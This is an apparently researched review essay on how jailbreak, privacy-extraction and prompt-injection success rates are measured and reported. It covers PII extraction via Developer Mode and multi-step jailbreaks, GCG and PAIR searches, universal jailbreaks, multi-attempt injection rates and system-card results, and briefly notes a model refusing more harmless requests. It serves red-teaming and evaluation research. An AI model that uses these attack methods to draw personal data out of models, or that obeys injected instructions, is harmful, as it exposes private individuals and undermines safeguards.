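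Those last figures are weak evidence of memorisation. The question has few possible answers, so a model answering at random could easily be right at least once in 66 tries. The fact-checking model also checked every personal detail in the response, including those the question hadn't asked for. The team confirmed ten people per model by hand, and some of those responses named the person's partner, which is much harder to guess. These checks show that the models can reveal true information, but not how often they do.

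A tester can supply the secret, which removes the uncertainty about whether the model memorized it. *Evaluating Language Model Reasoning about Confidential Information* (2025) tests whether a model protects information that only a user with the right password should receive. It uses both one fixed jailbreak template, wrapped around every request, and two search methods, GCG and PAIR, which look for a new attack prompt for each item. Because the tester provides the information, the results show how well the model keeps a secret but don't measure leaks of training data.

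### ChatGPT in 2023

Earlier privacy studies had mainly used variants of GPT-2, which had not been trained to refuse requests. *Multi-step Jailbreaking Privacy Attacks on ChatGPT* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2023) tested whether the same kind of attack worked on ChatGPT, which had. ChatGPT has changed many times since, so the success rates are out of date, but the study shows clearly that a model can refuse to reveal information it has memorized.

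One privacy-attack study compared three ways of asking a model for a person's email address or phone number. The first was to ask directly. The second used the public Developer Mode jailbreak template before asking. The third spread the same template over a longer conversation and encouraged the model to guess.

The study used only one jailbreak template, Developer Mode, in two arrangements. The team chose it for ethical reasons, because some public templates produced hate speech and Developer Mode did not in its checks. This was a sensible precaution, but we can't tell from the results how much another template would have changed the leak rate.

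The email addresses came from three groups: 88 Enron employees whose company addresses appear often in the emails, 100 people with rarely mentioned non-Enron addresses, and 50 university professors. The team collected five responses per person. The table shows the results for the 88 employees. Its last column is calculated from the published percentages.

| Prompt | Gave an address | Correct | Correct address among five responses |
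|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 0 | 0 | 7 |
| Jailbreak | 46 | 26 | 54 |
| Multi-step | 85 | 37 | 70 |
| Multi-step, ChatGPT picks from its answers | 83 | 51 | 69 |
| Multi-step, majority vote | 83 | 52 | 69 |

According to the paper, the "correct" column uses the first address that appeared in any of the five responses. This can't be right for the jailbreak prompt, because 54 people had a correct address among the five responses, while the first column counts only 46 people with any address. In the first three rows, the first two columns probably cover one response per person.

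The number of responses affects the paper's claim that direct prompts could not extract any personal information. Direct prompts extracted none with one response, but with five responses they produced the correct address for seven people.

ChatGPT refused less often with the multi-step prompt than with the jailbreak. It gave 39 more answers but only 11 more correct ones, so the share of answers that were correct fell from 57% to 44%.

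The contrast is sharper for the rarely mentioned addresses. ChatGPT gave an address for 50 of the 100 people after the jailbreak prompt and for 97 after the multi-step prompt. None was correct, even with five responses per person. Counting only refusals would therefore give the multi-step prompt a 97% success rate, even though it produced no correct addresses.

For the professors, the multi-step prompt raised the number of answers from 10 to 48 out of 50, but only two were correct, the same as before. With five responses per professor, each prompt produced seven correct answers. Li and colleagues conclude that the multi-step prompt makes the attack more accurate, but this is true only for the frequent Enron addresses.

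None of the prompts produced a correct phone number, so the team also counted numbers that shared at least six consecutive digits with the true one. With five responses, the jailbreak prompt produced such a match for 32 of 300 people in the Enron emails, and the multi-step prompt for 13. For the professors, the jailbreak prompt produced a match for 2 of 50, and the multi-step prompt for 16. The six digits may be only the area code and exchange, which colleagues in the same office often share, so these matches are weak evidence that ChatGPT had memorised anyone's number.

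#### The same questions with a search engine

Li and colleagues also tested the New Bing, which combined an OpenAI model with Microsoft's search engine. A direct question, without a jailbreak, produced the correct email address for 47 of the 50 professors and the correct phone number for 24. It also produced 17 of 20 frequent Enron addresses, but only 3 of 20 rare ones.

The team suspects that most of this success came from web search, since Bing often found the professor's own web page. The result shows how easily a chatbot can collect scattered contact details, but little about what the model had memorised. To measure memorisation in a chatbot that can search the web, a tester would first have to switch search off.

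### One query or hundreds

*PII-Scope* (Nakka, Frikha and colleagues, 2024), an earlier study by the Huawei group behind the 863-person test, looked at how much several prompts add when the model doesn't refuse. It mainly tested GPT-J, an open model from 2021 that was trained on the Pile and never had refusal training. Attempts on GPT-J usually fail because the prompt didn't bring out the address or the model didn't know it.

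Choosing the people to test took as much care as choosing the prompts. An existing dataset listed 3,333 people from the Enron emails, but they shared only 404 email domains (the part of an address after the @ sign). If an attack prompt includes other people's addresses as examples, one of them may reveal the domain of the address the tester wants. The team therefore kept one person per domain, then removed 32 people with unclear names. They set aside 64 of the rest as examples for the attacker, leaving 308 to test.

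They compared five types of attack:

- The true-prefix attack uses the text that came just before the address in the training data.
- The template attack puts the person's name into one of four short texts.
- The in-context attack adds correct names and addresses of other people as examples.
- PII Compass adds a passage of training text about someone else.
- Soft-prompt tuning adds a sequence of numbers that the attacker has trained to draw out addresses, which requires access to the inside of the model.

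The table shows the highest success rate of any single query and the share of people for whom at least one query worked. The phone numbers came from a separate group of 436 people.

| Attack | Queries per person | Email, best single query | Email, any query | Phone, best single query | Phone, any query |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True prefix | 256 | 15.6% | 39.0% | 4.1% | 11.7% |
| Template | 256 | 2.6% | 14.0% | 0.2% | 0.5% |
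| In-context | 440 | 8.1% | 23.4% | 1.1% | 1.8% |
| PII Compass | 768 | 8.8% | 28.9% | 1.6% | 8.2% |
| Soft-prompt tuning | 164 | 8.1% | 21.7% | 1.6% | 4.1% |

The true-prefix attack is best seen as an upper limit, because a real attacker is unlikely to have the exact text that preceded the address. The other attacks start from less information.

The results of privacy-attack studies depend heavily on the prompt's wording, even with one query. The best of the four templates imitates an email header, which resembles the text around addresses in the Enron emails. For the in-context attack, two well-chosen examples reached about 7.8%, roughly the same as 32 examples. Results for PII Compass varied by as much as 8 percentage points depending on the added passage, and a poor passage did worse than none.

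Tiny changes to a prompt can matter. Adding one five-token fragment raised the best template's success rate from 3.9% to 6.8%, while a very similar fragment raised it only to 5.5%. With 308 people, the gap between the two fragments is about four addresses, so some of it may be due to chance.

#### Is the increase fivefold?

Nakka and colleagues report that extraction rates rise "by up to fivefold" with more queries. The figure comes from the template attack, which went from 2.6% to 14.0%, a factor of 5.4. However, the 2.6% comes from queries in which the model chose its words partly at random. Without that randomness, the best template had already reached 3.92% with a single query. Measured from there, the increase is

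$$\frac{14.0}{3.92}\approx 3.6.$$

The true-prefix attack has the same problem. Its success rate rose from 15.6% to 39.0% with more queries, a factor of 2.5, but one query without randomness and with a longer prefix reached 21.5%. Measured against that query, the factor is about 1.8. More queries clearly helped both attacks, but the published factors are measured against a weaker single query than the attacker could have used.

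The responses in the in-context attack involved no randomness, so the rise from 8.1% to 23.4% must come from changes to the prompt's template, its examples and the number of examples. This is good evidence that different prompts extract different addresses. The 8.1% is the best score of any single prompt on the same 308 people, so a typical prompt would have scored lower and the gain over it would be larger.

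The reported number of those prompts doesn't match their description, which would be a problem for anyone trying to rerun the test. The text gives six sizes for the set of examples, 22 random selections and four templates, which makes 528 prompts. The reported total is 440, which is what five sizes would give.

Factors are even less informative when the rates are very low. On phone numbers, the template attack improved by a factor of 2.5 according to the paper, but this was a rise from 0.2% to 0.5% of 436 people, or from one phone number to two.

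#### What one query hides about a defence

The same team compared two versions of the LLaMA model that had received further training on the Enron emails, one on the original emails and one on emails from which an automatic tool had removed personal data. This cleaning cut the extraction rate by about two thirds (from 10.7% to 3.5%) with one template query, but by only 43% (from 30.2% to 17.2%) with 256 queries. A tester who used one query would have overestimated how much the cleaning helped.

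Further training also made GPT-J itself more likely to reveal addresses. After two passes through the Enron emails, a single template query succeeded for 13% to 26.6% of people, depending on the template. The best template still succeeded about twice as often as the worst, even though the model had memorized far more of the addresses.

These results don't show how current chat models would respond. The models in *PII-Scope* weren't trained to refuse requests, and Nakka and colleagues note that an attack on a chat model would first have to get past its refusal training. A prompt that works well on GPT-J by imitating an old email might not stop a chat model from refusing, and a jailbreak template has no refusal to overcome on GPT-J.

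### Varying the prompt or the model

More, Ganesh and Farnadi (2024), in *Towards More Realistic Extraction Attacks*, argue that tests with one prompt and one model underestimate what an attacker can extract. They used Pythia and OLMo, two families of open models that were not trained to follow instructions or refuse requests. The developers of both families released the training text and many checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during training.

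For the main experiment on Pythia, the team sampled 100,000 passages from the training text. They gave a model the first part of each passage and checked whether it continued with the exact words that followed. Longer prompts worked better on average, but some passages could be extracted only with a shorter prompt. Together, slightly different versions of the prompt extracted over 20% more text than the best single prompt.

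Removing or masking random words inside the prompt sharply lowered the extraction rate. Adding random characters in front of the prompt lowered it less and extracted a few new passages.

The team also ran a smaller test on personal data. They used a detection program to find 2,000 items in the Pile, such as names or contact details, and gave the models the text that came before each one. An attack succeeded if the correct item appeared anywhere in the model's next 100 tokens.

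| What the tester used | Items extracted |
|---|---|
| Best single setup | 22.16% |
| Several model sizes | 30.97% |
| Several checkpoints | 33.07% |

The increase from 22.16% to 33.07% came from changing the model while keeping the prompts the same. It is sometimes easy to mistake for an effect of varied prompts because the paper discusses both. The team left out its experiment with prompt lengths because the preceding texts differed in length. The result is evidence that different versions of a model reveal different personal data, but it does not measure how much several prompts would add.

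More and colleagues point out that companies often release models in several sizes and update them regularly, which gives attackers a similar choice. The comparison is reasonable for model sizes but less certain for checkpoints, because companies rarely release copies from the middle of training, and successive public versions may differ in their data and in how they were trained to refuse.

### Addresses that a model can guess

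Many email addresses consist of a first name, a last name and a common domain, so a model that has learned this pattern can produce the correct address of someone it has never read about, without having memorised it. Li and colleagues acknowledge this limitation of their own best result, because most of the frequent Enron addresses followed such a pattern.

Luo and colleagues measured how much of the answer was already in the prompt. If $s$ is the target, such as an address or phone number, and $p$ is the prompt, their basic measure is

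$$\text{cue}(s,p)=\frac{\text{length of the longest string that } s \text{ and } p \text{ share}}{\text{length of } s}.$$

If the target is the phone number 555 0142 and the prompt contains the fax number 555 0143, the two share their first six of seven digits, so the cue is 0.86. A model that gives the correct number may have done little more than change the last digit. Luo and colleagues recommend counting only successes where the cue is below a chosen limit.

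They tested three older multilingual models in 32 languages. These models also had not been trained to refuse. Prompting the largest model with the text that preceded an email address in the training data produced the correct address in 1.08% of cases. The average cue was 0.90 for these successes and 0.50 for the failures. Among cases with a cue below 0.5, the success rate was close to zero. For phone numbers, many successes came from prompts that already contained a nearly identical number.

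Prompts with only a person's name or a few other details did even worse. Across six templates, the largest model produced 172 correct email addresses, or 0.06% of attempts, and 143 of them were Gmail addresses. The few correct phone numbers were all in Russian, and in each case the person's email address contained the number.

Most of these addresses were probably guesses, but the choice of template still made a large difference to the counts. One template found 55 addresses in the largest model and 17 in the smallest, while another found nine in the largest and 42 in the smallest. A tester who used only one template could therefore have ranked either model above the other.

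The limit on cues may hide real memorisation, because it excludes addresses that follow a common pattern, and a model can memorise those too. A comparison with people outside the training data is more convincing. Luo and colleagues found that the models assigned about the same probability to correct addresses for people inside and outside the training data when the cues were equally strong. The models could also produce correct addresses for people outside the training data.

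These findings don't account for every earlier result. GPT-J produced 21.5% of addresses from the preceding text, compared with 1.08% for the largest multilingual model, so GPT-J may have memorised much more. The people in *PII-Scope* also all had different email domains, which makes their addresses harder to guess than a set of Gmail accounts. But the template attack reached 14.0% for email addresses and only 0.5% for phone numbers, which have no connection to a person's name. Nakka and colleagues give the connection between email addresses and names as one reason the addresses were easier to extract.

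### Picking the true answer

More prompts also produce more wrong guesses. In an ordinary jailbreak test, the attacker can often tell from a response whether it is useful, but in a privacy attack, a false email address looks just like a real one. The tester can identify the correct address using the answer key, while an attacker has to find it among all the others.

In the in-context attack on GPT-J, the best single prompt produced about 25 correct addresses from 308 queries, or one for every 12. All 440 prompts together produced about 72 from 135,520 queries, or one for every 1,900. Many of the guesses will have been duplicates, but an attacker using all the prompts would still have far more false addresses to rule out.

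The share of people whose address the attacker can actually identify is

$$\text{identified}=\text{Hit@}K\times q,$$

where $q$ is the chance of picking the true address when it is among the guesses. Li and colleagues measured this step on ChatGPT with two methods. One gave ChatGPT its own answers as a multiple-choice question, and the other took the most common answer. For the frequent Enron addresses, the majority vote picked the correct one for 52 of the 69 people who had it among their five responses, so $q$ was 75%. For the professors, it picked the correct one for only two out of five.

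Both methods raised accuracy on frequent Enron addresses by 16 to 17 points over a single response (the paper's text gives 10). Voting works if the model gives the true address more often than any other. It is much less likely to help when the true address appears in only one of 440 responses, which is the kind of success that a large set of prompts adds.

*PII-Scope* measures only whether the true answer is among the guesses. Nakka and colleagues suggest that an attacker could check the guesses by hand or rank them by the probability the model assigns to each. The results of Luo and colleagues cast doubt on ranking. Models assign high probabilities to addresses that resemble the name in the prompt, whether or not those addresses were in their training data, so ranking would probably place plausible guesses above unusual addresses that the model had memorised.

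An attacker can check some data by hand, such as by sending a message to an email address or calling a phone number, but this takes time and may alert the person. More and colleagues therefore call for research into when the cost of extra queries and checks outweighs the value of the data. Neither Hit@$K$ nor their own combined rates include that cost.

An average can also hide large differences in risk between people. With the multi-step prompt and a majority vote, ChatGPT revealed 28% of the 188 Enron addresses overall, but 59% of the frequent ones and none of the rare ones. Testers should therefore report results separately for people who appear often in the training data and people who appear rarely, when they know which are which.

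The study of 863 public figures argues for looking at the worst case, because any disclosure of private information harms the person concerned. On that view, a tester should try many prompts, since a wording that fails for everyone else may be the only one that reveals a particular person's data. But if the attacker can't tell the true answer from hundreds of false ones, the person's data is less exposed than the success rate suggests. A tester can cover both points by reporting how many people had a correct answer among the guesses, how many of those answers a stated selection method picked out, and how often the same prompts guessed correctly for people outside the training data.

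## What do developers and public bodies report?

When a company releases a language model, it usually publishes a system card, a document describing how it tested the model and what it found. A card can contain several figures for resistance to attack, each with its own rule for combining results across prompts and attempts, so two figures from the same card may measure different things.

### OpenAI's jailbreak tests of GPT-6 Astra

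OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes two jailbreak tests of GPT-6 Astra, which the company released in September 2026. Both tests use the model without the filters that OpenAI adds in its products.

The first test sends the model a fixed set of attack prompts on biological, violent and cyber topics. Other models wrote the prompts. One of them was GPT-Red, which OpenAI uses to attack its own systems. The score is the share of prompts that the model refuses, so it averages over many wordings rather than counting an attack as successful if any wording works. OpenAI describes the prompts but doesn't publish them, so other teams can't repeat the test.

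OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), an announcement published two days before the card, reports that Astra refused 91.5% of cyber jailbreak requests, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The announcement doesn't give the number of requests.

The comparison probably exaggerates the improvement, because the attacker models wrote the card's fixed set of prompts to break earlier GPT models. Suppose an old and a new model are equally weak, each complying with a random 10% of candidate prompts. If a tester keeps only the prompts that broke the old model, the old model will refuse none of them and the new one 90%, even though neither is safer. The real effect must be smaller, since related models tend to share weaknesses and GPT-5.6 Sol still refused most of the cyber requests. OpenAI describes the lower scores of the earlier models as expected. The result is good evidence that Astra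 resists known attacks, but weaker evidence that it would resist new ones.

As a precaution, OpenAI took half the prompts in each set from an attacker model that it had not used to generate Astra's training data. A high score on that half therefore can't come from Astra having trained on the same attacker's prompts.

In the second test, attackers hold a conversation with the model and adjust their approach after each answer. For a budget of $n$ attempts, the model succeeds only if it avoids giving unsafe help in all $n$ of them. This is the best-of-$n$ rule seen from the defender's side:

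$$\text{defender success}_n = 1-\mathrm{ASR}_n.$$

Each attempt in this test is a whole conversation, so ten attempts may contain dozens of messages. The attackers respond to the model they are attacking, which makes the test a fairer comparison of old and new models than the fixed set. OpenAI reports that Astra did better than earlier models on this test too.

The improvement may not have lasted. The blogger Zvi reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that OpenAI found regressions in jailbreak resistance in the later GPT-6.2 models and adjusted the models' refusal boundaries for high-risk requests.

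### Success after 1, 10 or 100 attempts

The clearest reporting by number of attempts is for prompt injection, not jailbreaks. In a prompt injection, someone other than the user hides a harmful instruction in material that the model reads while working, such as a web page or an email. The security company Gray Swan runs a widely used test of prompt injection, and developers publish its results as the chance of at least one success within a given number of attempts.

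The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives figures for that model at 1, 10 and 100 attempts. VentureBeat reported that Anthropic's next system card, for Opus 4.6, went up to 200 attempts. *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier, 2026) gives figures at 1 and 15 attempts. The last column of the table is calculated from the single-attempt rate, assuming that every attempt in every scenario has the same independent chance of success.

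| Model | 1 attempt | Later attempts | If all attempts were equally likely to succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 33.6% within 10 | 38% |
| Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 63% within 100 | 99% |
| Opus 4.6, operating a graphical interface | 17.8% | 78.6% within 200 | practically 100% |
| Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 5.5% within 15 | 7% |
| Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.0% within 15 | 3% |

The published rate is lower than the calculated one in every row, as expected when some scenarios are much harder to break than others. (The last two rows start from small, rounded figures, so their final column is rough.)

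The headline figure fell from 63% after 100 attempts in the card for Opus 4.5 to 2.0% after 15 attempts in the card for Opus 5. Part of that fall comes from the smaller number of attempts, but probably not most of it, because Opus 4.5 had already reached 33.6% within ten. The attacks may also have changed between the two tests.

The setting can matter more than the number of attempts. In a restricted coding environment, all 200 attempts against Opus 4.6 failed without extra safeguards, so a company that published only that result would have reported a 0% success rate. When the same model operated a graphical interface, the success rate within 200 attempts was 78.6% without extra safeguards and 57.1% with them.

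It is less clear whether an "attempt" means a new attack prompt or a repeat of an old one. OpenAI's card describes a benchmark of 1,810 curated attacks and gives the chance of at least one success within 1, 10 or 15 attempts, averaged over the harmful behaviours tested. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often* describes Gray Swan's newer public tracker as using 15 different attacks. If that description is right, the tracker's figure is the chance that at least one of 15 different prompts succeeds, and repeating one prompt 15 times would probably give a lower figure.

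OpenAI's own prompt-injection test uses a different measure, the average share of queries that the model resists. On that measure, resistance to hidden instructions rose from 96.23% to 99.79%, so failures fell by a factor of 18. On Gray Swan's attacks, the success rate within 15 attempts fell from 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 8.5% for Astra, a factor of about three. Converting both rates to single attempts, with the same simple assumption as in the table, raises that factor only to 3.5. A more likely explanation for the gap is that OpenAI's internal test relies on GPT-Red and OpenAI also used the GPT-Red approach to train Astra, so Astra may have improved more against that attacker than against others.

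#### The model or the product

Anthropic tested Opus 5 on ordinary harmful requests in both single messages and longer conversations. In both, the model handled the requests better on the company's own website, where a system prompt contains safety instructions, than through the programming interface without a system prompt. An attack success rate measured without a system prompt may therefore be too high for one product and about right for another.

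Anthropic also sells one model under two names, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. Zvi's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* explains that they differ only in that Mythos has more permissive safeguards, mainly for biology and cybersecurity. A jailbreak test that includes the safeguards could therefore give the two products different scores.

### One prompt for a whole set of requests

A universal jailbreak is a template that works on many different harmful requests without redesign. High union coverage, the share of requests that at least one template breaks, doesn't imply that a universal jailbreak exists. If each of ten templates breaks a different tenth of the requests, union coverage is 100%, but each template works on only 10%.

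When a tester searches for a universal jailbreak, the right unit to evaluate is a single prompt, because an attacker who has a universal jailbreak can use it on a new request immediately. With ten narrow templates, the attacker would first have to find out which of them works, if any does.

The difference grows when an attacker needs several answers. OpenAI assumes that someone misusing a model for biological weapons would need repeated, tailored help over many steps, so it worries less about one response that gets past one layer of defence. Suppose a plan needs ten answers, and a jailbreak has an independent 50% chance of working on each. The chance of getting all ten on the first try is $0.5^{10}$, or about 0.1%. The attacker can reword failed requests and try again, but each failure takes time and gives the company another chance to notice and ban the account.

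The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, ran this kind of search on GPT-5.5. Its testers found one jailbreak that drew out prohibited content for every malicious cyber request OpenAI supplied, including when the model worked as an agent over several turns, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. The search took about six hours, Digital Today reported.

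That result proves that such a jailbreak existed, but a jailbreak is "universal" only for a particular set of requests. A template that works on all of 20 randomly drawn requests could still fail on up to 14% of similar ones, at 95% confidence. It may also fail on requests about another subject, such as biology.

#### What a search that finds nothing is worth

For Astra, OpenAI retested old jailbreaks, varied them systematically and searched automatically for new ones. Part of this work used an estimated 200,000 A100-equivalent GPU-hours, or about 23 years on a single Nvidia A100 chip, counting only computation by the model under test. OpenAI's testers could also read the model's private reasoning and the safeguards' internal policies, which ordinary attackers can't see.

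The old cyber jailbreaks and their variations no longer produced working exploits on ExploitBench, a test of whether a model can turn known software flaws into attacks. But the automated search found new jailbreaks that got the model to help develop exploits, and OpenAI added defences against them.

Four private companies also searched for jailbreaks and received feedback on which layer of the safeguards had blocked them. OpenAI first checked whether a jailbreak made the model give more prohibited help, and then how much ability the model lost while jailbroken. None of the four companies found a jailbreak that met these criteria.

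This doesn't show that Astra has no universal jailbreak, and OpenAI expects that some exist for any model of this type. As with the failed campaigns that Kaur discusses, the result is reassuring only if the same testers would usually break a model with a known weakness. Expert testers at the UK institute quickly found a universal jailbreak in GPT-5.5, an earlier OpenAI model, but Astra has stronger defences, and the testers and criteria were different.

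#### Grading breadth

Few jailbreaks are completely universal or limited to one request. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, has proposed a scale between these extremes. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* describes the draft, which gives a jailbreak 0 to 3 points on each of four dimensions:

- how much the jailbreak lets an attacker do beyond what other available tools allow
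- how wide a range of tasks it works on
- how easy it is to use
- how easy it is to discover

On the second dimension, a jailbreak scores 0 if it works only for one specific action or target, and 3 if it works without redesign in at least two unrelated categories of cyberattack. The first dimension limits the overall rating, so breadth can't make up for a lack of harm. A template could work on every request and still rate low if it only gets a model to explain what any search engine would find.

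The Forum is taking comments on this first version and advises against relying on it yet. The scale rates individual jailbreaks, so it doesn't produce a success rate for a model. Its baseline also changes as other tools improve, so a rating from 2026 may not mean the same thing in 2028.

### Single messages against conversations

In 2026, the security company Cisco compared 15 closed models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Amazon and xAI. It sent each model 2,006 single-turn attack prompts from its own collection. It also made 6,986 multi-turn attacks in 1,456 conversations across the 15 models. Success rates ranged from 2.19% to 64.91% for single-turn attacks and from 7.89% to 88.30% for multi-turn attacks.

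Cisco sells a product that protects AI systems, and it ends its summary by recommending defences outside the model and naming that product. The company has an interest in finding that models are unsafe on their own, though this doesn't invalidate the measurements.

The two tests ranked the models differently. GPT-5.4's rate rose from 2.74% with single messages to 24.68% in conversations, and Gemini 3 Pro's rose from 18.10% to 73.35%. Amazon's Nova 2 Lite fell from 34.05% to 7.89%, the lowest multi-turn rate. Cisco concludes that a single-turn rate does not reliably predict how a model behaves in a conversation.

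That conclusion fits the results, but the number of turns may not explain the whole difference. If conversations only gave an attacker more chances after the same opening message, the success rate could not fall, yet it fell by 26 points for Nova 2 Lite and 35 for Nova Lite. Something else must have differed between the tests, possibly the attack methods. The single messages used techniques such as paraphrase and impersonating another AI, while the conversations used five strategies, including role play, splitting a request into parts and gradual escalation. To measure the effect of turns alone, Cisco would have had to use the same requests and the same basic approach in both tests.

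The multi-turn figures are also less precise. If the conversations were divided evenly among the models, each model had about 97 conversations, with nearly five attacks per conversation. For GPT-5.4's rate of 24.68%, the 95% margin of error is about 4 percentage points if all the attacks were independent, and about 9 if attacks in the same conversation always had the same result. The very large differences between models hold under either assumption.

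The multi-turn rate for xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast was 88.30% when the model answered directly and 43.47% when it reasoned first. Both modes share the same model name, so reports need to state which one was tested.

For each of the five strategies, the success rates against the most and least vulnerable models were between 80 and 89 percentage points apart. Cisco therefore recommends that developers publish the success rate for each strategy separately. It tested models such as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which their developers have since replaced, so the rates don't describe the newest versions.

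### Other ways to score a model

FAR.AI asks how much an attacker would have to spend to jailbreak a model reliably into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. According to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro could each be jailbroken for less than $300, while Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol resisted the attacks. Measuring cost puts templates, attempts and search time on one scale, so the tester doesn't need to fix the number of attempts in advance. But the cost depends on the tester's skill. A better attacker might have jailbroken the same models for less, and the two that resisted did so only against the effort FAR.AI put in.

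A different approach is to cover as many requests as possible. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) tests Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 with four families of automated attack on 7,826 harmful requests. The test generated hundreds of thousands of attempts, which is at least 25 per request across the two models combined. With so many attempts, false successes are a serious risk, so the team had every apparent success judged again.

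A developer can lower almost any of these success rates by making the model refuse more, including when it shouldn't. In a test by the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, Astra with its safeguards refused 82.9% of the requests it should have refused, compared with 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But it answered only 95.3% of the harmless ones, compared with 99% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduces an index that scores models on both refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones. It combines four public tests with the company's own test of common attack techniques. A single index makes it easier to choose between models, but two models with the same score could differ greatly in their resistance to jailbreaks.

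### Who reports what

| Test | Prompts and attempts | What the figure means |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, fixed set | Many attack prompts written by other models | Share refused |
| OpenAI, conversations | Up to $n$ adaptive conversations | Success only if the model resists all $n$ |
| Gray Swan prompt injection, in the OpenAI card | Up to 15 attempts per scenario | Chance that at least one succeeds |
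| UK AI Security Institute, GPT-5.5 | One jailbreak on every cyber request supplied | Whether a universal jailbreak was found |
| Cisco | 2,006 single messages per model, plus conversations | Success rate for each type of attack |
| MLCommons benchmark | Single-turn attacks from eight categories | Share of unsafe responses under attack |
| *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* | As many as the attack needs | Cost of a reliable jailbreak |

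Comparisons are safest within one row and one round of testing, such as between two models in Cisco's conversations. Even identical figures can measure different things. Astra failed to refuse an average of 8.5% of OpenAI's cyber jailbreak requests, while Gray Swan's injections had an 8.5% chance of succeeding at least once in 15 attempts.

Comparisons between companies are most reliable when one outside group tests all the models. Gray Swan's public tracker does this for prompt injection, with results ranging from 2.3% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon to 94.3% for an open model from Nvidia. Gray Swan says it pays for these public tests itself and controls the conclusions, though it also develops safety tests jointly with Nvidia.

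Comparing figures from different companies' documents needs more care. OpenAI's card gives a 27.0% chance of a successful injection against GPT-5.6 Sol within 15 attempts, while the comparison that Schneier relays gives 20.0%. Both figures apparently come from versions of the same benchmark, but the sets of attacks may differ, and OpenAI warns that its figures for older models may come from later versions of those models. Astra's 8.5% and Opus 5's 2.0% are therefore not quite comparable. If Astra's figure shrank in the same proportion as GPT-5.6 Sol's, it would be about 6%, still three times that of Opus 5. The order of the two models is probably right, but the size of the gap is uncertain.
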